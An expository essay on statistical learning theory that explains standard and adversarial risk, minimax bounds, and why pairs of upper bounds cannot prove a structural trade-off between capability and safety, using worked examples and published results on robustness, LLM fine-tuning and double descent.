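# How to prove that a trade-off between capability and risk in machine learning is structural

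## Standard risk, adversarial risk and what a bound says

A machine learning algorithm takes example inputs, such as photographs of moles, together with the correct answers, and produces a rule that gives answers for new inputs. Statistical learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies how often such rules are wrong and how much data it takes to reduce their error rate.

Research from 2014 onwards showed that highly accurate image classifiers make mistakes on pictures with almost imperceptible alterations. Engineers responded by training classifiers to withstand these alterations, but those classifiers often did worse on unaltered pictures. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that robust training improved accuracy on unaltered pictures when data were scarce and reduced it when data were plentiful. They asked whether the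 loss was a fault of the training method or an unavoidable result of pursuing two different goals.

People now make similar claims about AI safety more broadly, saying that a system cannot be both very capable and very safe. Such a trade-off is structural if it applies to every learning method that has the same information, not only to one algorithm or family of models. Proving that a trade-off is structural, or checking a proof of this, requires exact definitions of the two things that supposedly conflict.

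### Loss, risk and learners

A predictor is a function f that takes an input x and returns an answer. A loss is a number that measures how bad that answer is when the correct answer is y. Classification usually uses the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Inputs and their true labels come from some probability distribution P. The standard risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh, unaltered input from P. With the 0–1 loss this is just the probability of a mistake:

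$$R_0(f) = P\{f(X) \neq Y\}.$$

In practice nobody knows P, and people have only a sample of n input-label pairs drawn independently from it. A learner is any rule that turns a sample into a predictor. Examples are copying the label of the nearest training example, a neural network together with its training recipe, and a rule that ignores the data and always returns the same predictor. The definition is deliberately wide so that a theorem about every learner also covers methods that nobody has invented yet.

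A learner's risk depends on which sample it happens to draw. Theorists either average the risk over samples or give a bound that the risk exceeds only with small probability. Averages are enough for most of what follows.

### Adding an attacker

Now suppose that an attacker may move each input before the predictor sees it, by a distance of at most r. This r is the attack radius. The adversarial risk, in the form that Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, use, is

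$$R_r(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x' :\, \|x'-X\| \le r} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') \neq Y\}\Big].$$

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can find a point within distance r of a randomly drawn input where f gives the wrong answer. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) describes the same idea as a penalty of 1 for every point that a perturbation can move into the opposite class. The attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so adversarial risk is never lower than standard risk, and the two are equal when r is 0.

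The correct answer for an altered input is still the label of the original. This makes sense for a picture of a cat with a few changed pixels, which is still a picture of a cat. It is less clear that it makes sense when r is large enough to reach inputs whose true label is different, since the old label still counts as correct there. A maximum distance also doesn't capture every kind of attack. Tsipras and colleagues adopt it as the most common benchmark, but they note that other researchers have studied rotations, shifts and smooth deformations of images, and that the right set of alterations depends on the application.

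"Risk" has a different meaning in AI policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the main aim of risk assessment as understanding how severe and how likely a potential harm is. This report uses "risk" only for expected loss and "harm" for the everyday sense of "risk".

Low standard risk represents capability, while adversarial risk only partly represents harm. Adversarial risk does not measure severity, because the 0–1 loss counts confusing two breeds of dog and overlooking a tumour as equal errors. It also mostly leaves out likelihood, because its definition assumes that an attacker targets every input and always finds the best attack. A lower adversarial risk therefore means that an attack would work on fewer inputs. Whether it also means less harm depends on who attacks and what people let the system control.

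### A worked example

Let the inputs be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, the label be 1 for inputs above one half and 0 otherwise, and the attack radius be 0.05.

The correct rule predicts 1 exactly when the input is above one half. It never errs on ordinary inputs, so its standard risk is 0. But an input at 0.47 has label 0, and an attacker who moves it to 0.51 changes the prediction to 1. An attacker can do the same to every input within 0.05 of one half. The adversarial risk is therefore 0.1, the probability that an input falls between 0.45 and 0.55.

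A rule that always predicts 1 is wrong on the lower half of the interval, so its standard risk is 0.5. Its adversarial risk is also 0.5, because moving the input doesn't change the prediction.

| Rule | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 above 0.50 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Predict 1 above 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Predict 1 above 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Always predict 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

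If robustness meant only that attacks never change the answer, the constant rule would be perfectly robust. Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, make a similar point about stability, which is insensitivity to small changes in the training data. They note that an algorithm that always outputs a constant function is perfectly stable but statistically meaningless. Adversarial risk avoids this problem because it counts ordinary mistakes as well as those an attacker causes.

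No rule can get its adversarial risk below 0.1. Each input x between 0.4 and 0.5 can be paired with the input x + 0.1, which has a different label. The attacker can move either input to the point halfway between them, x + 0.05, and whatever a rule predicts there is wrong for one of the two. At least one member of every pair therefore counts as an error, and these errors have total probability at least 0.1. The correct threshold rule thus minimizes both risks at once, so there is no trade-off on this distribution.

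### Excess risk

In the example, the inputs determine the labels exactly, but usually they do not. If one label in ten is wrong at random, even someone who knows P perfectly will disagree with a tenth of the labels. Excess risk removes this unavoidable error by subtracting the risk of a stated benchmark from the predictor's risk. The benchmark is usually the Bayes predictor, the best possible predictor when the distribution is known. With two labels and the 0–1 loss, the Bayes predictor picks whichever label is more probable given the input.

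Papers define adversarial excess risk in two reasonable ways. Some subtract the lowest adversarial risk that any predictor achieves on P, while others, such as Zhang and colleagues, subtract the lowest standard risk. The correct threshold rule has an adversarial excess risk of 0 by the first convention and 0.1 by the second. The difference is the risk that the attack adds even for someone who knows the distribution. The choice of benchmark matters when comparing two theorems about "adversarial excess risk", because a quantity that shrinks to zero with more data under one convention may level off above zero under the other.

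### The minimax risk

To measure how hard a learning problem is, rather than how good one learner is, we need more than the lowest risk on a single distribution. A learner that ignores its data and always returns "predict 1 above one half" has risk 0 on the example above without having learned anything.

The standard remedy is to judge each learner by its worst case over a whole class of distributions. Write $\mathcal{P}$ for the class, S for a sample of size n, and A(S) for the predictor that the learner A builds from it. The minimax risk is

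$$\inf_{A}\ \sup_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{S}\big[R_P(A(S))\big],$$

where $R_P$ is the risk under P. The symbol "sup" (supremum) means the largest value, or the limit that the values approach if there is no largest, and "inf" (infimum) is the same for the smallest. Read aloud, the formula is "the smallest, over all learners, of the largest, over all distributions in the class, of the expected risk". To work it out one would fix a learner, find the distribution on which it does worst, write down its risk there, and then look for the learner whose worst case is least bad.

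The order of the two operations is essential. We choose the learner first, and it must work for whichever distribution follows. If we chose the distribution first, we could tailor a learner to each one, and the problem would look trivial. We must also restrict the class of distributions, because no learner can have a strong guarantee over every distribution.

In a natural class for the example, the inputs stay uniform and the true threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner that always picks one-half now does badly, because its standard risk is 0.5 when the true threshold is 0 or 1.

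The formula also works with adversarial risk or excess risk in place of $R_P$. A variant for two risks, the constrained minimax risk, includes only learners that keep the second risk within a given limit.

### What an upper bound and a lower bound assert

Hardly anyone computes a minimax risk exactly. Theorists trap it between two numbers, and each number takes its own proof.

An upper bound guarantees that a given learner's risk is at most a given amount. For example, one learner places its threshold midway between the largest input with label 0 and the smallest input with label 1. (If one label is missing from the sample, the learner uses the corresponding end of the interval instead.) The true threshold lies in the gap between these two points, so the learner's threshold is off by at most half the gap's width. The expected width is at most 2/(n+1), so the learner's expected standard risk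 is at most 1/(n+1), wherever the true threshold is. Since one learner achieves this, the minimax risk is also at most 1/(n+1).

A lower bound proves that no learner in a stated set can bring the risk below a given amount. For the threshold problem, consider two possible true thresholds that are 1/(n+1) apart. More than a third of the time, no sample point falls between them. The data are then identical under both thresholds, and no predictor can be right for both in the interval between them. Every learner therefore has a worst-case expected standard risk of at least about 0.18/(n+1).

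An upper bound need only hold for one learner, but a lower bound must hold for all of them. Rigollet and Hütter (2023) make this distinction in *High-Dimensional Statistics* when they ask whether any estimator could improve on their upper bounds. Showing that one could requires only a better estimator and a proof that it is better, but showing that none could is much more arduous, they write, because it is "a statement about *all estimators*".

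A lower bound of this kind guarantees only that each learner does badly on some distribution in the class, and that distribution may change with the learner and with n. For example, the learner that always outputs one half is perfect if the true threshold is one half.

An upper and a lower bound match when they concern the same quantity, rest on the same assumptions and agree up to a constant factor. The threshold problem has matching bounds, since its minimax standard risk lies between 0.18/(n+1) and 1/(n+1). Often the bounds differ by more than a constant factor, as in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016). When there is such a gap, nobody knows whether a better learner exists or a stronger lower bound is true.

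### Rates, and "equal up to constants"

The two threshold bounds differ by a factor of between five and six, but a theorist would say that they agree because both fall like 1/n. For most purposes, the important property is the rate, which is how fast the risk falls as the sample size n grows. Two quantities $a_n$ and $b_n$ are equal up to constants if there are positive numbers c and C, the same for every n, such that $c\,b_n \le a_n \le C\,b_n$. Rigollet and Hütter point out that ignoring constant factors lets one write a rate in a simple form, such as σ²d/n instead of 7σ²d/n, where d is the number of unknown parameters and σ² is the noise level. A learner is "rate optimal" if its worst-case risk equals the minimax risk up to a constant.

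A difference in rate is more serious than a difference in constants, because the ratio between two rates such as 1/n and 1/√n grows without limit as n grows. Halving the risk takes twice the data at the rate 1/n and four times the data at the rate 1/√n. Some papers present the same information through the minimax sample complexity. The survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) defines this as the smallest n that guarantees a chosen target risk for every distribution in the class.

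Constants can still matter in practice. A risk of 100/n has a better rate than a risk of 1/√n, but it is larger until n passes 10,000. A theorem about rates may therefore be of little use to someone with a few hundred data points.

Some risks do not go to zero, however much data the learner has. Suppose the true threshold is one half and the attack radius is 0.05, as before. Once the midpoint learner places its threshold within 0.05 of the truth, its adversarial risk is exactly 0.1. More data continues to lower its standard risk, but its adversarial risk stays at 0.1.

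### When must one risk rise as the other falls?

A small change to the example makes standard and adversarial risk conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, keep the inputs uniform on the interval but divide it into stripes as wide as the attack radius, with alternating labels. A radius of 0.05 gives twenty stripes. The correct rule still has standard risk 0, but its adversarial risk is 1 because every input is within the attack radius of a stripe with the opposite label. A constant rule has 0.5 for both risks, and no rule has a lower adversarial risk. So no rule minimizes both risks here, whereas one rule did in the single-threshold example.

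We can settle both cases with arithmetic because we know the distribution. A real learner has only a sample, and a claim that a trade-off is structural must also hold for learners nobody has tried. How could we prove, under those conditions, that lowering one risk must raise the other?

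## Why upper bounds cannot establish a trade-off

Upper bounds on two risks cannot prove a trade-off between them, because an upper bound limits how large a risk can be but not how small. Researchers often argue for a trade-off by taking a training method with an adjustable setting, proving an upper bound on each risk, and observing that one bound falls and the other rises as the setting changes. But if the rising bound is loose, the risk beneath it can fall at the same time.

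Suppose a method has a setting s between 0 and 1, and its standard and adversarial risks are both 0 for every s. Then the standard risk is at most s, and the adversarial risk is at most 1 − s. Lowering one bound always raises the other by the same amount, even though the method has no trade-off between the two risks.

Published error bounds can also rise while the error itself falls. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks on increasing numbers n of examples from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The networks' error on new digits fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, while two published bounds, computed for the same networks, grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.7. The bounds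 grew because they depend on the size of the network's weights, which increased with the amount of data. The mismatch was milder when training used larger batches, but in the original setting, anyone who read the bounds as errors would have wrongly concluded that more data increases error.

### What a trade-off rules out

We can plot each learner as a point on a graph, with standard risk on the horizontal axis and adversarial risk on the vertical axis. Upper bounds on both of a learner's risks place its point in a rectangle with one corner at the origin. A trade-off means that there is a region near the origin where no learner's point can lie. More upper bounds give more rectangles, but each rectangle constrains only one learner's point.

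*Truly Supercritical Trade-offs for Resolution, Cutting Planes, Monotone Circuits, and Weisfeiler-Leman* (2024) contains a picture of this kind for proof complexity, the study of how large a formal proof has to be. Dots mark the combinations of two size measures that known upper bounds show are achievable, and shading marks the combinations that no proof can have. The shaded region is the trade-off, and it has to be proved separately from the upper bounds.

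*Better Regret Rates in Bilateral Trade via Sublinear Budget Violation* (2025) proves a theorem of the form needed to establish a trade-off. A broker sets prices for a buyer and a seller over T rounds and may run a limited deficit. Any algorithm that keeps the total deficit within $T^{\beta}$, for β between 3/4 and 6/7, loses at least on the order of $T^{1-\beta/3}$ compared with the best fixed choice. The paper also gives an algorithm with a matching upper bound.

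Refuting a trade-off is much easier, because a single learner with good upper bounds on both risks is enough. Take the midpoint learner for the threshold problem, with a true threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 and an attack radius of 0.05, so that no rule can have an adversarial risk below 0.1. If the learner's threshold is off by d, its standard risk is d and its adversarial risk is at most 0.1 + d. The expected value of d is at most 1/(n+1), so on average the learner comes within 1/(n+1) of the best possible value of both risks at once. This rules out any larger conflict on this class of distributions.

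Both bounds must hold for the same learner at the same setting. One setting can have a low standard risk and another a low adversarial risk whether or not there is a trade-off.

### Two guarantees about fine-tuning

Claims about language models sometimes rest on pairs of upper bounds. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) studies the effects of fine-tuning, or training further on a particular task, a model already trained to behave safely. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the task data contain nothing malicious.

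A language model assigns a probability $P(y|x)$ to each possible answer y to a prompt x. Chen and colleagues describe the desired behaviour by target distributions over answers: $\mu_f$ for the task and $\mu_s$ for safety. The person doing the fine-tuning may not have the original safety data, so they use a substitute with prompts from $\hat{D}$ and a target $\hat\mu$. They then choose the model that minimizes

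$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \cdot \text{proxy safety loss},$$

where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target answer, and the penalty λ sets how much weight safety gets.

The capability gap $G_f$ is the model's excess risk on the task, and the safety gap $G_s$ is its excess risk on the original safety data. Both are averages of a Kullback–Leibler divergence,

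$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is the extra loss from predicting q when the answers really follow p. It is zero only if p and q are equal, and its unit is the nat.

Theorem 1 in the paper concerns safety. If the set of available models includes the targets and the log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, then

$$G_s = O\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\right) + O(\text{mismatch between the true and proxy safety data}).$$

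The paper splits the mismatch into one term for the prompts and two for the answers. The theorem is an upper bound, even though it is written with an equals sign, because O(·) means "at most a constant times".

Theorem 2 concerns capability:

$$G_f \le \lambda \sum_{x} \hat{D}(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat\mu(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big),$$

where the sum runs only over prompts that occur in both the task data and the proxy safety data. The proof compares the fine-tuned model with an imaginary one that gives the task answers on every task prompt and the proxy safety answers on all others. The fine-tuned model minimizes the total objective, so its total cannot be higher than the imaginary model's. Its shortfall on the task is therefore at most the extra penalty that the imaginary model pays on the shared prompts. The shortfall may be much smaller, and nothing in the proof prevents it from being zero.

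As λ grows, the safety bound falls and the capability bound rises. Chen and colleagues write in their abstract that the results characterize the "fundamental limits" of the trade-off, but in the body of the paper they say more exactly that a larger λ increases the upper bound on the capability gap. They also analyse a second strategy, which keeps the model's parameters close to their original values, and their two theorems about it also give upper bounds. None of the four theorems rules out a model with both gaps equal to zero.

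Chen and colleagues also ran experiments with Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They first trained it on Orca, a general set of instructions about summarizing, reasoning and similar tasks, and treated this as the safety training. They then fine-tuned it on other data with five values of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. A smaller capability gap came with a larger safety gap. The loss of capability was smallest for a set of code edits that shares few prompts with Orca, which is consistent with Theorem 2.

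These results are weaker evidence for a structural trade-off than they seem. "Safety" here means the loss on Orca's ordinary instructions, not whether the model refuses dangerous requests, and both gaps come from training data. The direction of the curve also follows from the method. If one model minimizes the objective at a small λ and another at a large λ, the large-λ model cannot have the higher proxy loss or the lower task loss, because then one of the two would not be the minimizer at its own λ. In the runs that produced the curve, Orca was both the safety data and the proxy, so the graph shows the same two quantities that the objective trades against each other. The direction of the effect was therefore almost certain in advance, though its size is a finding about this model and training recipe. Measured curves like this one need to be assessed separately from theorems.

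### One prompt and two answers

A very small case shows how far the bounds can be from the true values. The following calculation is mine and does not come from Chen and colleagues.

Suppose there is only one prompt and two possible answers. The task target gives them probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the proxy safety target gives them (0.1, 0.9). The model that minimizes the objective is then a weighted average of the two targets,

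$$P_\lambda = \frac{\mu_f + \lambda\hat\mu}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of λ = 10, the model's distribution P_λ is about (0.17, 0.83). Theorem 2 bounds the capability gap by 10 × KL(μ̂‖μ_f), or 17.6 nats, while the true gap, KL(μ_f‖P_λ), is 1.27 nats. As λ grows, the bound increases without limit, but the true gap never exceeds 1.76 nats, its value when the model copies the proxy target exactly.

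A loose bound might still correctly indicate a trade-off, so the safety gap itself matters too. That gap depends on the true safety target, which the proxy may represent badly. If the true safety target is (0.9, 0.1), the same as the task target, the safety and capability gaps are equal for every model and cannot conflict.

The bounds still move apart, as the table shows. The safety bounds use the constants from the proof of Theorem 1, assuming that every available model gives each of the two answers a probability of at least 0.1.

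| Penalty λ | Bound on capability gap | Bound on safety gap | True value of both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 55.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 13.7 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 17.6 | 9.6 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 176 | 9.2 | 1.69 |

Raising λ makes the model less safe and less useful, so the best choice is λ = 0, where both gaps vanish. Someone who looked only at the bounds would wrongly infer a trade-off, because raising λ lowers the bound on the safety gap and raises the bound on the usefulness gap. Theorem 1 is still correct, and its mismatch terms account for most of the safety bound here, which indicates that the proxy is poor.

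### A real lower bound for the same example

Now suppose that the proxy is accurate, so the true safety target is (0.1, 0.9), while the task target is still (0.9, 0.1). A short argument proves that the two aims conflict for every model.

Let p and q be the two targets, m their average, and Q any model's distribution over the two answers. Expanding the logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|Q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|Q) = \mathrm{KL}(p\|m) + \mathrm{KL}(q\|m) + 2\,\mathrm{KL}(m\|Q).$$

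The left side is the sum of the capability gap and the safety gap. The last term on the right is never negative, and the other two do not depend on the model. Those two add up to twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. For these targets, their sum is 0.736 nats.

The two gaps therefore add up to at least 0.736 nats, whatever the model's architecture or amount of training data. A model that gives each answer a probability of one half reaches this minimum, with each gap equal to 0.368 nats. A model that is perfect at the task has a safety gap of 1.76 nats. Unlike the two theorems, this argument does not depend on λ or the training method.

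The conflict comes entirely from the assumption that the same prompt calls for both behaviours. If task prompts and safety prompts differ in a way that the model can detect, it can follow p on task prompts and q on safety prompts, and both gaps are zero. No prompt then occurs in both sets of data, so the sum in Theorem 2 is empty, which proves that the safety penalty does not reduce capability. The legitimate use of an upper bound is to refute a supposed conflict in this way.

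The refutation works only if a single setting of the model's parameters can produce both behaviours, and a small model may have too few parameters to do so. The two aims would then conflict for that model, but a larger one might achieve both, in which case the trade-off would not be structural.

The task and safety objectives conflict only on the prompts they share. If the ambiguous prompt makes up 5% of both the task prompts and the safety prompts, and the model can tell all the others apart, the lower bound on the sum of the gaps is 0.05 × 0.736, or about 0.037 nats. Claiming a structural conflict between safety and capability this way requires showing how often the same input, with all its context, calls for incompatible answers.

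### When "lower bound" means that an inequality is tight

Some theorems are called lower bounds but are not lower bounds in the sense that a trade-off requires. One appears in a paper by Zhang and colleagues, in a section headed "Lower bound". The paper does show a real conflict between standard and adversarial risk, but it does so with a striped distribution, not with that theorem.

The theorem refers back to an upper bound in the same paper. Let f be a predictor that gives each input a positive or negative score, whose sign is the predicted label. Training cannot easily minimize the 0–1 loss, so engineers replace it with a smoother surrogate loss φ. Zhang and colleagues prove, under mild conditions on φ, that for every predictor, every distribution and every constant c > 0,

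$$R_r(f) - R_0^* \le \psi^{-1}\big(R_\phi(f) - R_\phi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-X\|\le r}\phi\big(f(x')f(X)/c\big).$$

The left side is the adversarial risk minus the lowest possible standard risk. The first term on the right is the excess surrogate risk on ordinary inputs, converted into 0–1 loss by ψ, a function that depends on φ. The second term measures how far an attack can change the score. The paper's training method, TRADES, minimizes a version of the right side.

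The "lower bound", Theorem 3.2, is that for any number θ between 0 and 1 there are a distribution, a predictor and a constant c for which the left side of the inequality equals θ and the two sides are arbitrarily close. So nobody can improve the inequality for all distributions and predictors at once. But this only shows that some bad predictor exists, while a lower bound on the minimax risk has to hold for every learner.

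The proof of Theorem 3.2 uses a distribution on two inputs, where the positive label is at least as likely as the negative one at both, and a predictor that always outputs "negative". This predictor does badly only because it outputs the wrong label. Always outputting "positive" gives the lowest possible standard risk, and since no attack can change that output, it also gives the lowest possible adversarial risk. Accuracy and robustness therefore do not conflict on this distribution.

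An inequality that is tight for some distribution can be loose for the one that matters. Zhang and colleagues tested theirs on images of the digits 1 and 3. The left side was about 0.006, and they reported differences between the two sides of 0.0059 to 0.0068, so the bound was roughly twice the true value. That is good by the standards of the field, but the true value can still change differently from the bound.

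### Lower bounds on the wrong quantity

Even a theorem that holds for every learner may not bound a risk from below if the quantity it bounds is only used in an upper bound on that risk. Common examples of such quantities are measures of how complex a class of predictors is and measures of how much information a trained model reveals about its data.

Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, work with complexity. They started from a puzzle: one network reached about 96% accuracy under attack on its training images and only 47% on new ones. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its best-fitting member can match random coin flips on the sample. A standard theorem states that, with high probability, every predictor in the class satisfies

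$$\text{risk} \le \text{training error} + \text{constant}\times\text{complexity} + \text{sampling error}.$$

Yin and colleagues prove that for linear classifiers the complexity under attack is never smaller than the ordinary complexity. They also prove that the complexity under attack grows with the number of input dimensions unless the sum of the weights' absolute values is bounded.

This is a valid lower bound on complexity, but complexity appears only on the right side of the inequality. Increasing the right side weakens the guarantee and does not change the risk. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is for complexity rather than generalization. They add that Rademacher complexity gives the correct rate for uniform convergence, which is the largest gap between training error and risk over the whole class, and in many settings for generalization too. But a learner returns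 only one member of the class, which need not be the one with the largest gap. Whether complexity rises under attack also depends on how it is measured. Yin and colleagues cite a result that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, does not increase under attack, although Rademacher complexity does.

A recent result on information has the same limitation, and in this case we know how far its bound is from the true value. In *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, Yueksel (2026) considers an experiment in which someone draws n pairs of examples and flips a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training set. For each pair, an observer then sees the difference between the trained model's losses on the two examples. The loss-difference conditional mutual information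 is the number of bits, at most n, that these differences reveal about the coin flips.

This number gives an upper bound on the generalization gap, the difference between a model's risk and its average loss on the training data. If the losses contain no information about which examples the learner used, the model must do equally well on the examples it used and those it did not. A model whose losses contain a lot of this information can still generalize well, because an upper bound only limits how large the gap can be.

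Yueksel proves a trade-off between accuracy and information by showing that accurate learners must reveal a lot of information. The theorem covers linear predictors with certain smooth losses, in a number of dimensions at least proportional to the sample size n. When n is close to the smallest sample size that allows a given accuracy, every learner that reaches that accuracy on a whole family of distributions reveals on the order of n bits for at least one of them. No learner can reveal more than n bits, so the lower and upper bounds match up to a constant factor.

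Accuracy and generalization do not trade off in this setting, because every learner, accurate or not, has a generalization gap of at most a constant times 1/√n. The loss differences between paired examples are tiny, but their signs reliably show which example in each pair was in the training set, so each difference carries almost a full bit of information. The usual bound multiplies the square root of the information by the full range of the loss, so it ignores how small the differences are. In Yueksel's measurements, with n from 50 to 3,000, the bound stayed at 2.1 or more, above the largest gap the loss allows, while the true gap fell from about 0.017 to about 0.0003. The bound was between 128 and 6,290 times too large, and it became looser with more data.

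A lower bound on information can still matter to someone who cares about privacy. Yueksel's proof also implies that accurate learners in this setting cannot satisfy a strong form of differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect the result. But establishing a trade-off between accuracy and risk would require a further proof that high information leads to high risk, and in this setting it does not.

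### How the U-shaped curve misled people

The history of the best-known trade-off in machine learning shows what can go wrong. For decades textbooks taught that as a model becomes more complex, its error on new data first falls, because it captures more of the real patterns, and then rises, because it starts to fit the noise in its training data.

The usual explanation was the bias–variance trade-off. For a squared-error loss, a learner's expected risk is the sum of unavoidable noise, squared bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the learner's average prediction over all the samples it might have drawn. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the idea to a statistician who called it an "uncertainty principle" in 1952. It became popular in machine learning after a 1992 paper by Geman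 and colleagues, who wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance".

The sum does not prove this. If two quantities add up to a total, both can fall together as long as the total falls. Much of the theoretical support came instead from upper bounds. For a finite class H of predictors, for example, with probability at least 1 − δ every h in H satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}},$$

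where $\hat R(h)$ is the error on the training data. A larger class can fit the training data better, which lowers the first term, but it raises the second. The right side therefore tends to be U-shaped as the class grows.

We can conclude that the risk itself is U-shaped only if the bound is about equally loose for small and large classes. A textbook that Neal quotes explicitly assumes that the bound "tends to be equally loose for different learning models". Neal points out that such bounds do not show that a complex model will have high variance or high error, and that showing this would require a lower bound for the cases that occur in practice.

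Choosing a model by its upper bound is reasonable. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2026) defends one such procedure, structural risk minimization, which picks the predictor with the smallest sum of training error and a penalty for complexity. ("Structural" here refers to a sequence of nested or otherwise ordered classes, not to structural trade-offs.) The procedure gives the user the best available guarantee. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants such guarantees must accept some preference for simplicity. This is a claim about guarantees, not about the errors of every complex model.

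Experiments then found complex models with low error. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, fitted models with a varying number of random features to 10,000 handwritten digits. As the number of features grew to 10,000, the error on new digits followed the familiar U-shaped curve and then rose to a sharp peak. At the peak, the model had just enough features to fit every training example exactly, and its predictions on new digits were useless. With still more features, the error fell again, to below the bottom of the U. Belkin and colleagues named this pattern "double descent" and also found it in neural networks and collections of decision trees.

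Their explanation shows why the upper bounds stopped tracking the actual error. Beyond the peak, many functions fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. Extra features give it more functions to choose from, including smoother ones, so the chosen function becomes simpler even though the class becomes more complex. A bound that covers every function in the class has to allow for the worst one, which the method never picks.

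Neal measured bias and variance directly and found that both can fall as a neural network becomes wider. Geman and colleagues had already seen variance fall in the largest networks in their 1992 experiments, but they attributed this to problems with the training process and kept their conclusion.

Complexity can still be harmful. Neal lists several methods for which experiments show a U-shaped curve, such as nearest-neighbour prediction, and in ordinary linear regression with fewer parameters than data points, an exact formula shows that variance rises with the number of parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that double descent does not mean that larger models always generalize better. The shape of the curve also depends on how complexity is measured. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) depicts the double-descent curve as a path along two axes of complexity, and *Classical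 Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) reports that the curve becomes U-shaped when plotted against the effective number of parameters that a model uses on new data, instead of the raw number. There may well be a trade-off along that axis, but bounds based on the raw number of parameters could not have established it.

Some trade-offs between bias and variance apply to every method. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* (2020) proves this by deriving lower bounds on the variance of any estimator with small bias.

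## Stating the trade-off so that it can be proved or refuted

The claim that a system cannot be both capable and robust is too vague to check, unlike a theorem about the variance of every estimator with small bias. It leaves open which systems it covers, on what data, and how much of one quality a designer must give up for the other. The first step towards a proof is to write the claim with its quantifiers, phrases such as "for every learner" and "for some distribution". This requires five choices, and changing any one can make a true claim false.

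### Choosing the quantifiers

A structural trade-off has to hold for every learner, so the set of learners should be as large as possible. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* gives a small example of an impossibility that comes from restricting the answers. The task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1 from a single draw X, knowing that the mean is either −1 or 1. No estimator that may answer only −1 or 1 has zero bias for both means, because it would have to be right every time and the two distributions overlap. Once any real number is allowed as an answer, X itself is an estimator with zero bias.

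The class of distributions can be too small or too large. If it contains only one distribution, a learner can have the best answer built in. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if the class allows arbitrarily large means, any finite limit on how far one data point can move the estimate makes the worst-case risk infinite. That trade-off is real but uninformative, so they study classes in which the mean has a known limit.

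A claim also needs to specify how much data and computing time the learner has. Some conflicts exist when the learner has only n examples but not when it has unlimited data, which amounts to knowing the distribution. Lower bounds for learners with a realistic amount of computing time usually rest on an unproved assumption that some other problem is hard, so a theorem that also covers learners with unlimited time is stronger.

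Each risk needs a benchmark, and the choice of benchmark affects how large a conflict looks. Suppose that some requirement raised a learner's adversarial risk in the threshold problem from 0.101 to 0.11, where 0.1 is the lowest possible. The excess over the lowest possible adversarial risk grows tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, but the excess over the lowest standard risk, which is 0, grows by 9%.

The last choice is whether the claim holds for some, most or all distributions in the class. Minimax lower bounds establish it for some. In the bias–variance case, the weakest kind of result is that an estimator with small bias at every parameter value has large variance for at least one. The conflict does not arise if only one parameter value is considered, because an estimator that always returns that value has no bias and no variance when it is the true value.

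Sometimes a stronger result is possible. *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* proves one for estimating the height of a smooth curve at one point from noisy observations. An estimator with a small bias on all curves must have a large variance on every curve, except those near the edge of the class. A small variance, however, does not force a large bias on every curve. For example, averaging nearby observations gives the same variance for all curves, but the bias vanishes on any curve where the errors to the left and right of the point cancel.

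A claim about "most" distributions needs a probability measure over the class to define "most". If the average risk under this measure is at least a and no risk exceeds 1, then at least a fraction a/2 of the distributions have a risk of at least a/2. With an average risk of 0.2, for example, this bound guarantees a risk of at least 0.1 on only a tenth of the class, so a claim about most distributions usually needs its own proof.

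### One risk, a sum or a curve

A lower bound on one risk alone shows that a problem is difficult, but not that there is a trade-off. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves that when the inputs in each class follow a normal distribution, no learner can bring the adversarial excess risk below a certain level, and that one learner comes very close to that level. This result measures how hard robust classification is in that model, but it doesn't establish whether the best robust learner also has the lowest possible standard risk.

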